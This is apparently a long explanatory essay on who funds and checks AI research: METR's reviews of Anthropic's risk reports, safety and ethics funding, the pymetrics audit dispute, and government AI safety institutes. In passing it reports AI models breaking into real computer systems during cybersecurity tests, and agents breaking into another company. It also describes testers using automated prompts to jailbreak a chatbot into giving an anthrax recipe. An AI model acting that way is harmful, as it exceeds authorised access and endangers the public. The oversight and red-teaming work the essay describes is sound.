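The other argument is about influence. Amodei calls his version the "race to the top", in which a company that develops AI responsibly raises the standard for everyone. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a reply in which Amodei says responsible practices are "hugely more effective if the company practicing them is at the frontier". His evidence includes Anthropic's strong safeguards against biological weapons and its support for a California AI safety law, both of which he says were costly to the company. A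 researcher who agrees can help set that standard, and may also worry that someone less careful would otherwise take the job.

Amodei was answering Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate who had compiled a list of counterexamples. The list included the latest version of Anthropic's safety policy, which dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it couldn't show that the risks were under control. Amodei defended the change as necessary flexibility. The problem with the race-to-the-top argument is that it requires the company to stay near the front, so each step that keeps it there can count as a contribution to safety. The argument would be more convincing if its supporters said in advance what would make them abandon it.

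Critics also worry that safety staff give a company legitimacy, because customers and politicians may find a risky project more acceptable when thoughtful people work on it, even if those people can't change anything. Companies do make some changes. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some training to improve safety after their models misbehaved in 2026. Insiders may have influenced those decisions, but the incidents were also public and embarrassing, so it is hard to tell from outside how much the insiders mattered.

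Legal agreements can also keep researchers from speaking publicly. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. After Vox reported this, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and the company dropped the condition. Ordinary confidentiality rules still bind current and former employees, so a researcher who resigns can say that the company is reckless but may not be able to release the documents that prove it.

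Bengio also has a stake in the answer. He runs LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build safe AI using a different approach, and his letter was partly an invitation to join such efforts. These efforts also make the advice more practical, since researchers can now leave a frontier company and continue their research. They may still have to work with much less computing power and without being able to see the strongest models.

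### What can an outsider with access find out?

A company could give some outsiders access to information that its employees may not be free to discuss. METR, the nonprofit that tests AI models, has done several reviews of this kind. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk from AI agents that the companies used internally.

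Its reviews of Anthropic show how much depends on the terms. In August 2026, Anthropic published a long report on the catastrophic risks its models posed as of mid-July. It raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that the misbehaviour it knows about should do little harm, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring would probably catch much of the rest.

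Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed that argument for METR in October. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but for a different reason. They relied mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. This reassurance is short-lived, because the next model will probably be more capable. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

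The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. It was still useful, because examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But they couldn't check whether the report was accurate or complete. For an earlier review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers could also send Anthropic written questions and interview its staff.

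An episode that summer shows why completeness matters. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems, and found three. In August, while gathering records to share with METR, its staff noticed a set the search had missed, which contained a fourth. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the search that followed, of roughly 481 million records, which found no other case as serious. Anthropic found the fourth break-in because it had to prepare records for an outside reviewer, a benefit of outside review that wouldn't appear in the reviewer's findings.

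Companies sometimes disclose their own failures too. The August report revealed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons hadn't run on contractors' conversations for eleven months. Mowshowitz, who often criticizes Anthropic, credited the company in *Anthropic Risk Report* for admitting mistakes like this. Readers still learn only about the failures that the company noticed and chose to include.

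In mid-October, Anthropic began giving six METR staff desks, company computers and nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team. Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reported for a Japanese news site that the company would have no veto over their risk analysis. Anthropic's public report had said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Within weeks of gaining access, METR calculated from the private version that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, as *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out. The public wording was accurate but much less informative than the number.

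That difference could matter for the company's own rules. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but said Anthropic might already have crossed its early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research.

The reviewers knew far more in November than in October, but the public could check less of their reasoning. Anthropic had the power to block or censor the October review but made no redactions. For the November work, it redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still publish its overall conclusions and say where the redactions mattered.

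It is therefore fair to ask whether METR can be trusted. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) responds in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that a bank can't remove its supervisor, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it reviews. METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a building with some of them.

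METR's record doesn't settle the matter. Earlier in the year, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) accepted the company's rating of "very low" risk but found several of the supporting claims weak. METR did something similar in October. This pattern could mean that METR is reluctant to reject a company's conclusions, or that the models really did pose little risk. But an evaluator that wanted only to please its host wouldn't have called the host's report far from adequate.

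Independence wouldn't solve everything. Cotra argues that there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make claims precise enough for anyone to verify. Even an AI evaluator with full access to a company's systems still has to decide what counts as passing, because the field has no equivalent of the accepted standards that accountants use to check a company's books.

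METR's reviews of Anthropic are also about catastrophes, so they reveal little about whether a chatbot gives some users worse advice or makes others dependent on it. Strauss and colleagues want outside researchers to have access to study those questions too. Under their proposal, approved academics could study limited samples of usage records with private details protected, accredited auditors could see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed. Companies would get some legal protection in return, since the records researchers need to find a harm are often the same ones lawyers would need to sue over it.

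## Who pays for research outside the companies?

A few very rich donors have paid for most AI safety research outside the companies, and governments have also funded it since 2023. AI ethics research has relied more on older foundations, universities and public science grants, along with some money from technology companies.

### Counting the money in AI safety

The most detailed record for AI safety is a dataset from July 2026, which lists 323 events between 2005 and mid-2026, such as grants, new organisations, influential papers and laws. Its compiler used funders' announcements, tax filings, company reports and histories of the field, and gave each event a year, a research area, a source and a confidence rating. The itemised grants total about $764 million. The table shows the largest sources of funding and, for comparison, the FTX Future Fund.

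| Source | Itemised grants |
| --- | --- |
| Open Philanthropy | $177 million |
| UK AI Security Institute | $159 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $144 million |
| ARIA, a British government research agency | $74 million |
| Future of Life Institute | $39 million |
| Canada's AI safety institute | $36.5 million |
| FTX Future Fund | $19 million |

The total is only a rough guide. It comes from 79 entries, so it must leave out many small grants. Open Philanthropy's yearly totals add up to about $305 million, far more than its itemised grants. Figures for its 2024 spending on technical safety also vary, with counts of $28 million, $40 million and about $50 million, depending on who counted and how.

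It is unclear whether government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, as the compiler concluded. The itemised grants support that conclusion, with about $339 million from governments, nearly all of it since 2023, and roughly $230 million from philanthropists since the start of 2022. But about three-quarters of the government money is in announced budgets, some covering several years ahead, and researchers may not have received it yet. The compiler also had no 2025 total for Open Philanthropy, which directed over $140 million to technical safety that year. Including it could easily make the philanthropic total larger than the government one.

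Governance grants rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023. The growth looks smooth partly because the published series skips 2019. That year, Open Philanthropy gave $55 million over five years, three times the governance total for 2023, to found a policy centre at Georgetown University.

Theory and strategy fell from 67% of events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, while technical work rose to about 60%. Work on theory and strategy continued, but other kinds of work grew faster. Theory and strategy made up six of the nine events in the first period and about five of the 82 in the last, which was much shorter.

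The dataset's main weakness is that its compiler searched recent years far more thoroughly than early ones. For the early years, the compiler relied heavily on later histories, which tend to cover famous institutes and omit small technical projects. The dataset may therefore overstate theory's early share, and the record 24 organisations founded in 2024 may partly reflect the more thorough search.

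The dataset also lists only about $1 million in grants for interpretability, the largest safety subfield at the main conferences. But companies pay for much of this research, and a general grant to an organisation that does some interpretability work would appear under another heading.

### Three donors and their money

Open Philanthropy distributes the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In November 2025 it became Coefficient Giving and reorganised into 13 funds that other donors can join. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, puts its giving since 2014 at more than $8 billion, mostly for causes other than AI, such as global health.

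In early 2025, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers service 80,000 Hours, estimated that the couple's foundation supplied over half of all philanthropic money for AI safety. Many organisations got about 80% of their budget from it. Todd also reported that the foundation had recently stopped funding several areas, including many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on whether AI systems could be conscious, and groups linked to the rationalist community, such as MIRI. Each decision may have been reasonable, but organisations that lost this funding often had no comparable donor to ask.

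Coefficient Giving has acknowledged the problem. It estimated that the projects it recommends to other donors do two to five times as much good per dollar as the last projects its main foundation funds, because the foundation is badly placed to fund some good ones. For example, private foundations can't pay for political campaigns. Coefficient Giving has also had few people to assess proposals. In late 2025, the three grant investigators on its technical safety team were responsible for the $140 million.

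The FTX Future Fund briefly looked like an alternative. Between February and August 2022 it gave at least $18.7 million to AI safety, including $6.6 million to Redwood Research. When FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's company, went bankrupt that November, the grants stopped and some recipients had to return money. People who had left jobs to start projects with this funding now had to compete for money from the remaining donors.

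The Survival and Flourishing Fund has been steadier. It distributes money mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and its yearly giving grew from about $5 million in 2020 to $35 million in 2025, with a peak of $42 million in 2023. Several recommenders estimate how much good an additional dollar would do at each applicant. Software then simulates how each recommender would spend a budget, and the donors use the results to decide what to fund. One enthusiastic recommender can get a project funded even if the others are indifferent, which gives unusual ideas a better chance than a majority vote would.

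These donors are less separate than they look. Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried's company all invested in Anthropic in its first two years.

### From grants to researchers

About $326 million of the itemised money went to building up the field, more than went to any single research area. This includes large government programmes and fellowships such as MATS.

A MATS fellow spends about three months on a project with a mentor, often someone at an AI company or a safety nonprofit. The programme pays a stipend and provides housing, an office and computing power, so a physics graduate can try the field without first finding a job in it. Some fellows get an extension of six months or more to finish a paper they can show to employers. Mentors choose their fellows and usually suggest the projects, so donors to MATS are also funding more of the work that mentors consider important.

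By MATS's own count, about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety. But the programme selects people who already want such a career and turns away most applicants, so many alumni might have entered the field anyway. Comparing them with applicants who narrowly missed a place would be a fairer test of the programme's effect.

AI ethics researchers more often train through ordinary doctorates and university jobs. The field also has fellowships, and Deborah Raji, who led the later audit of face analysis software, has held one from the Mozilla Foundation. A doctorate takes much longer than MATS, but a student whose salary comes from a university department depends less on a single donor's view of what matters.

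### Who pays for AI ethics?

Nobody has published a comparable total for AI ethics, and one would be hard to calculate. A foundation may pay for a study of hiring software under a programme on civil rights or labour. A law professor who writes about risk scores may need no grant, because research is part of the job.

Some individual sums are public. In 2017, the Omidyar Network, which the founder of eBay set up with his wife, joined the Knight Foundation and other donors in a $27 million fund for AI ethics and governance, based mainly at Harvard and MIT. The Ford and MacArthur foundations were among the donors who gave $3.7 million to start DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute. Both have also supported Data & Society and the AI Now Institute.

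Technology companies also pay for some of this research. In 2019, Facebook promised $7.5 million for an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich. *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) cites a finding that a large majority of AI ethics faculty at top American computer science departments had received money from big technology companies. FAccT's sponsors in 2021 included the Ford and MacArthur foundations, Google DeepMind, Facebook, Microsoft and OpenAI. The community remains divided over such sponsorship. Young and colleagues wanted a public registry of research funding across computing, which would also allow an estimate of the total.

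Some public grants include private money. In 2019, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and Amazon each committed $10 million over three years to research on fairness in AI. Amazon had no say in which proposals won. The NSF later ran a $20 million programme on safe learning systems, and Open Philanthropy paid part of the cost.

Government support also has political risks. In 2025, under the Trump administration, the NSF cancelled more than a thousand grants, many related to diversity or misinformation. Researchers who study discrimination were more exposed to these cuts than researchers who study whether a model hides its abilities.

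The largest new commitment comes from Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations announced in October 2025. Its members, which include Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla and the Omidyar Network, promised $500 million over five years, or about $100 million a year. Coefficient Giving directed more than that to technical AI safety in 2025. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Humanity AI covers democracy, education, culture, work and security, and much of its money will probably go to campaigners, artists and schools.

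### The pymetrics dispute

The best-documented argument over whether money influences findings concerns pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants with online games. A model compared each applicant's play with that of people who already did the job well, and recommended applicants on that basis.

Pymetrics promised that its models followed the four-fifths rule from US employment guidelines. The rule divides a group's pass rate by that of the most successful group. If 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants pass, the ratio is 0.75, and a ratio below 0.8 can prompt an investigation.

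In 2020, the company paid Northeastern University for an audit. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) reported in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* that the software checked the rule correctly. They fed it deliberately distorted data but couldn't get a biased model past the checks. However, they found that a data scientist at the company could technically upload a model without checking it, although a checklist of over 100 questions and a second reviewer made this unlikely.

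FAccT published the paper in 2021. Four of its eight authors worked for pymetrics, including the chief executive, and the company later advertised its product as independently audited. Christo Wilson, who led the audit, was on FAccT's executive committee when the conference accepted the paper.

Young and colleagues objected the following year. They compared the arrangement with drug research, where company-funded trials tend to favour the company even when their methods are sound, because a sponsor can influence which questions researchers ask and which results they publish. They doubted that the pymetrics paper would have appeared if the audit had gone badly. Reviewers may also not have known who paid, since FAccT hides authors' names during review and didn't yet require authors to disclose funding at that stage.

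The auditors had anticipated much of this. Wilson and colleagues argued that if only unpaid audits counted as objective, only people who could afford to work for nothing would do them, and graduate students might have to work unpaid. They therefore took the money as a grant to the university and received all of it before delivering their findings. They kept their tests secret from pymetrics and retained the right to publish bad results after giving the company 30 days to fix any problem. Wilson posted the contract, budget and final report on a web page called *Algorithm Audits*.

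These protections work well against a company that wants to change the findings, but less well against one that helps decide what gets studied. The auditors had agreed beforehand not to challenge the four-fifths rule or look at combined groups such as Black women. They also didn't assess whether the games predicted job performance, or examine the company's yearly checks on models already in use.

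That last omission mattered. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained records of about 4.2 million real applications that pymetrics had processed between 2018 and 2022. The company could not edit or veto their work. Across all jobs, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule.

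But US guidelines apply the rule to each job separately. If 60% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants are recommended for one job, and the reverse for another, both groups have an overall rate of 50% when applicant numbers are equal, even though both jobs fail the test. Bommasani and colleagues found that 10.6% of the 772 positions they could test failed for Black applicants, after correcting for the number of tests. Those positions received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications. Most applicants hadn't stated their race, so the researchers expect the true extent to be larger.

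This doesn't prove the 2021 audit was wrong. Wilson and colleagues checked models before release, using a balanced sample of past players, and the people who later applied for a particular job could easily have differed from that sample. The audit was probably accurate about the question it was designed to answer, which is roughly the kind of bias that Young and colleagues had described.

Even with independent funding, Bommasani and colleagues needed the company to hand over its data, and they signed a confidentiality agreement to get it. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* argues that audits alone won't make companies accountable, and proposes common standards that regulators would enforce.

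### Are AI safety's evaluators independent of their donors?

AI safety has a less direct version of the same problem. A nonprofit that evaluates a company's model may take no money from the company but depend on a donor who has invested in it. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) examined twelve organisations that had called for "meaningfully independent" evaluators inside AI companies. Bak-Coleman argues that many of them belong to a network in which the same donors invest in AI companies and support the charities that fund evaluators, while staff move between all three.

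There are many examples of such moves. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes moving from a senior research job at the donor to helping design the character of Anthropic's chatbot. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, also joined the company in 2025.

According to Pollard, Moskovitz and Tuna tried to reduce the conflict of interest in 2025 by moving their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit, so that they wouldn't profit personally. Bak-Coleman expected this defense and considers it irrelevant, because the question is whether the public would trust the arrangement. Few people would accept an inspector of oil companies who was funded by a charity with ties to oil, however honest the inspector was.

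That is a strong argument about trust, but it isn't evidence that any evaluator changed a finding. Some organisations in this network have been very critical of the companies. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced that the center, which has received money from Open Philanthropy, had signed a statement attacking Anthropic's "reckless" attempt to build AI that improves itself. The announcement came just before the company sold shares to the public. Still, public criticism is easier to notice than a project quietly dropped because a donor might not like it.

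The donors also increasingly depend on the AI industry for their money. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, describes a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving to Redwood Research. Redwood is one of two outside groups that OpenAI asked to investigate after its agents broke into another company. Coefficient Giving's chief executive expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both list their shares. Funding for scrutinising AI companies would then rise and fall with those companies' share prices.

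### The Anthropic founders' pledges

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. Its seven founders have each promised to give away 80% of their stake, which was worth $112 billion altogether at the initial share price. That is almost 150 times the total of all itemised grants in the AI safety dataset, which spans two decades.

Researchers can't count on the money yet. Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the pledges aren't legally binding and that the founders haven't settled who will receive anything, or when. The founders may have to wait up to a year to sell most of their shares. Employees' gifts could arrive sooner, from the spring of 2027. Canelakes cites an estimate that staff have pledged about $23 billion in stock, which the company would match with roughly $53 billion. Much of this money may go to global health, animal welfare or other causes.

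If much of the money does go to AI safety, researchers could depend on the people whose company they are supposed to examine. Giving away the shares wouldn't end the founders' involvement. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) explains that a founder could donate 98% of their shares and still help decide how the founders' controlling vote is cast. A charity that still held donated Anthropic stock would also lose money if its research drove down the price.

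This funding could influence the field without anyone threatening a researcher. Donors who made their fortune at Anthropic may sincerely believe that careful companies should build advanced AI, and so prefer technical research that helps those companies do it. Campaigners who want all companies to stop building it would probably get less money. The funding could still produce a lot of useful work, including experiments that no university could afford, but the field would have had much more money to test one theory of how to make AI safe than to test the others.

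Some effective altruists have suggested that groups doing sensitive work, such as advising governments on AI, should refuse large gifts from people with a stake in the industry. Other groups could accept the money on terms that protect them if they displease the donor. Northeastern's auditors received all their money before they delivered their findings, and a donor could similarly pay several years of a grant in advance. The researchers could then criticise Anthropic without risking their current grant, though the criticism could still hurt their next application.

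## What research institutes have governments built?

Since 2023, several governments have set up institutes to test AI companies' models, often before the public can use them. The institutes' researchers are on government salaries, so they don't depend on donors with shares in those companies, but they still need access to the models.

Britain built the first of these institutes, the AI Safety Institute. In 2023, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at Downing Street. He recalled that the pace of development was "surprising even to them", according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star. That November, Sunak hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and announced the institute, which grew out of a government taskforce set up a few months earlier.

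The European Union and the 28 countries at the summit, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that mentioned bias and privacy but was mostly about the most capable models. A smaller group, without China, agreed with leading companies that governments should help test new models before release. The US announced its own institute the same week.

The British institute was an unusual public body because it would see products early but have no power to stop them. A drug regulator can keep a medicine off the market, and a university can usually study only what a company already sells.

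### What does the British institute do?

Much of the institute's work is attacking models. When journalists visited in May 2026, four of its staff were trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused, so they used a program to send it thousands of prompts until it gave them a recipe. The staff report such failures to the company that made the model, which tries to fix them. The Star reports that the institute has found major gaps in the safeguards of every leading model it has tested.

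Other tests measure what a model can do without trickery. One simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI completed it much faster. The AI Security Institute, as it is now called, also found that recent open models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier, a narrower gap than it had measured through most of 2025.

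The institute also studies ordinary users. For a paper in *Science*, its researchers and their colleagues had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with 19 language models. Further training aimed at persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and the instructions researchers gave a model could make it up to 27% more persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In a separate survey of about 2,000 people, the institute found that a third had used AI for emotional support or companionship in the past year. Many AI ethics researchers would consider both subjects part of their field.

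The UK AI Security Institute's tools have spread more widely than its test results, many of which it shares only with companies and government agencies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that Inspect, the institute's free software for running evaluations, is popular with other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the US.

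It also funds outside research. An early programme offered 20 projects up to £200,000 each to study how AI could cause harm across society, for example through deepfakes or failures in finance. A larger programme, the Alignment Project, started in 2025 with about £15 million and had £27 million by February 2026, when it announced its first 60 projects. Some of that money came from AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, so the programme isn't fully separate from the industry.

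The AI Security Institute says it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations staff. In October 2026, the government promised another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Staff other than senior leaders can earn up to £145,000, which is high for the British civil service but low for an AI company. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and, after joining the institute, sold his stake, which would now be worth a great deal.

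### Testing by permission

The institute's researchers can test a model only if its developer lets them. They also don't learn how companies trained their best models, which makes it harder to work out why a model misbehaves.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave the UK AI Security Institute access to Mythos, a model it was keeping from the public because of its hacking abilities. No other government body outside the US got access. The institute published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. By September, Anthropic had withheld the next version, Mythos 5.1, from the institute. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to let the US government test new models before Britain did. An American official said this was "because they're American companies".

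The White House dropped its request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days without assured access. A company can release a model in less time than that, and the British government had no legal means of getting the models itself.

A committee of MPs took up the problem in November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) calls the institute's work invaluable but stresses that it isn't a regulator. Voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that the institute will get access to new models, or that a company will act if the institute thinks a model is less safe than the company does. The MPs want a legal right of access and a power to restrict or halt a model's release.

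Legal powers would make access more reliable, but they could make companies less open about everything else. At present, a company that shows the institute a weakness gets free expert help fixing it. If that weakness could block a launch, the company's lawyers would probably want a say in what the testers see.

The institute has gained political influence. On 29 November 2026, its directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI's abilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", although they called this highly uncertain. Burnham read the passage to MPs the next day (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The institute will propose international standards for the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

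### What did the new names change?

In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The science and technology department, which runs the institute, called this a "reset" (DSIT, 2025). It said the institute would focus on the most serious risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also gained a team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home Office.

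Critics found the list revealing. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* quotes the technology site The Register, which told readers to enjoy their "biased, racist AI" as long as they didn't use it for terrorism or sex crimes. The research itself probably changed less than this suggests. The institute had concentrated on dangerous capabilities from the start, and it published the persuasion study and the survey on emotional support after the renaming. But a researcher there who wanted to compare a chatbot's advice to Black and white users would now have to explain why the study didn't fall under the excluded subject of bias.

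The change went further in the United States. Wang notes that President Biden's 2023 order on AI seemed to use "safety" for everything from civil rights and lost jobs to biosecurity. A broad term lets people with different worries support the same policy, but it also gives a new government that dislikes one of those worries a reason to drop it. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

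Changes to research contracts followed within weeks. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which housed the American institute, developed tests with help from a consortium of outside organisations whose members signed a standard research agreement. In March 2025, *Wired* reported that a new version of the agreement had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills NIST wanted members to contribute. The new version no longer encouraged work on finding and correcting discrimination by gender, race, age or wealth, or requested tools that track where online content came from. It asked members to prioritise "reducing ideological bias".

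In April 2025, around the time it began cancelling grants, the NSF announced that research whose impact was limited to subgroups defined by protected characteristics didn't fit its priorities. It also ruled out research on combating misinformation if the research could be used to infringe on free speech. An official could read the first rule as excluding an audit of how well face analysis software works on women with darker skin. The researchers could reply that accurate software benefits everyone, but they would be shaping their proposal to fit the rule.

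In June 2025, the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said earlier officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The centre would test for risks from hacking and biological and chemical weapons, examine foreign AI systems, and oppose foreign rules it considered a burden on American companies.

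That autumn, the centre evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found that they were easier to hijack than American models and repeated four times as many misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party. This was a reasonable study of bias in a language model's answers, but the kind of bias the centre still measured was towards a foreign government rather than against a group of users.

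By November 2026, the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to match Trump's preferred term for AI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that the centre has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. One director lasted days and the next a few months. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and two former officials said that its staff had been asked to report informally to the White House.

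Some people quoted in the report fear that officials will tone down findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence. The second group may be right about the money, but outsiders can't judge the findings while the centre keeps them private. The centre's partners can still publish. In October, the company Scale AI released a test of chemistry risks made with the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the test as a tool for government agencies.

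### Institutes in other countries

Later summits spread the British model. At Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed to cooperate on AI safety science, and a network of institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco that November. Its founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the US. In December 2025, the network also dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

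The summits' names changed too. Paris held an "AI Action Summit" in February 2025, and New Delhi held an "AI Impact Summit" a year later. Both spent more time on jobs, access to the technology and economic growth than the Bletchley summit had. Britain and the US refused to sign the final statement in Paris.

| Body | Started | Legal power over developers | Main subjects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
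| UK AI Security Institute | 2023 | None | Hacking, chemical and biological weapons, loss of control, manipulation |
| US centre | 2023 | None | Hacking, chemical and biological weapons, foreign models |
| European AI Office | 2024 | Can demand information and access, and impose fines | The same severe risks, plus copyright and fundamental rights |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | 2024 | None | Testing methods, languages, authenticity of content |
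| IndiaAI Safety Institute | 2025 | None | Bias, deepfakes, privacy, auditing tools |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | 2025 | None | Severe risks from advanced AI, international cooperation |

The European AI Office has the legal powers that the British MPs want. It is part of the European Commission and enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. A code of practice for complying with the rules names four severe risks that developers must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, hacking and harmful manipulation. Developers also have to consider risks to fundamental rights, such as freedom from discrimination, but the code gives much less detail about how to test for these.

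Singapore designated an existing research centre at Nanyang Technological University as its AI safety institute. Singapore and Japan led an exercise in which members of the network tested two models' safeguards in ten languages, including Malay, Telugu and Kiswahili. The safeguards tended to work slightly less well in languages other than English. This matters for security, because a criminal can translate a request, and for fairness, because Telugu speakers get a less safe product. Singapore's media regulator separately recruited people from nine Asian countries to look for cultural stereotypes in models' answers.

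India's institute works through universities and other partners. The government programme behind it has funded projects on reducing bias in healthcare models, detecting deepfakes and auditing algorithms. This research looks more like the AI ethics community's work than the British institute's research does.

China's association brings together existing universities, laboratories and state research bodies, and represents them abroad. Separate Chinese rules require companies to check chatbots for banned political content and discrimination. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so the British change from "AI Safety Institute" to "AI Security Institute" is difficult to translate.

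African governments have built the fewest research institutes. Kenya joined the network without having its own institute, and the African Union's 2024 AI strategy focuses more on bias, lost jobs and threats to African cultures than on testing the most capable models. Those priorities are reasonable for governments with little money. But a hacking tool built on an American model works just as well against a Kenyan bank, so Kenya still depends on tests that others choose and carry out.

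### Who writes the International AI Safety Report?

The Bletchley summit also commissioned a review of the science, which became the *International AI Safety Report*. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and the British institute provides the secretariat. Ninety-six experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025. Thirty countries, the EU, the United Nations and the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries) each nominated someone to an advisory panel.

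The writers summarise existing research and do not do new experiments or recommend policies. Panel members and outside reviewers from companies and civil society comment on drafts, but Bengio and the writers decide what goes in. A government can therefore object to a finding but cannot delete it. It can also decline to back the report, as *Time* reported the US did for the second edition, in February 2026, after supporting the first.

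The two editions divide the risks under the same three headings, but the second covers fewer of them.

| Heading | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious use | Harmful fake content, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons | The same four |
| Malfunctions | Unreliability, bias, loss of control | Unreliability, loss of control |
| Effects on society | Jobs, unequal research capacity between countries, market concentration, environment, privacy, copyright | Jobs, human autonomy |

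The number of risk sections fell from 13 to eight. Most of the eight cover harms that already happen to some extent, so future harms did not simply replace present ones. People use AI for scams and cyberattacks, models produce false information, and the new section on autonomy deals partly with people who rely on companion chatbots. Loss of control is the clearest example of a harm that mostly hasn't happened yet. The six dropped subjects are largely about who gains and who loses from AI, such as the groups that biased models treat worse, the artists whose work the models were trained on, and the countries that can't afford to build one.

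The safety report leaves those subjects to other assessments, and in February 2026 the United Nations appointed a 40-person scientific panel with a wider remit. But politicians who want one authoritative summary may well read only the safety report.

### Do regulators already handle discrimination?

Britain and the US have both told their institutes to focus on security, and the International AI Safety Report has moved in a similar direction. Critics object that public money is going to tests of what models could do in a disaster, while there is little research on people who lose work because of AI or are treated unfairly by it.

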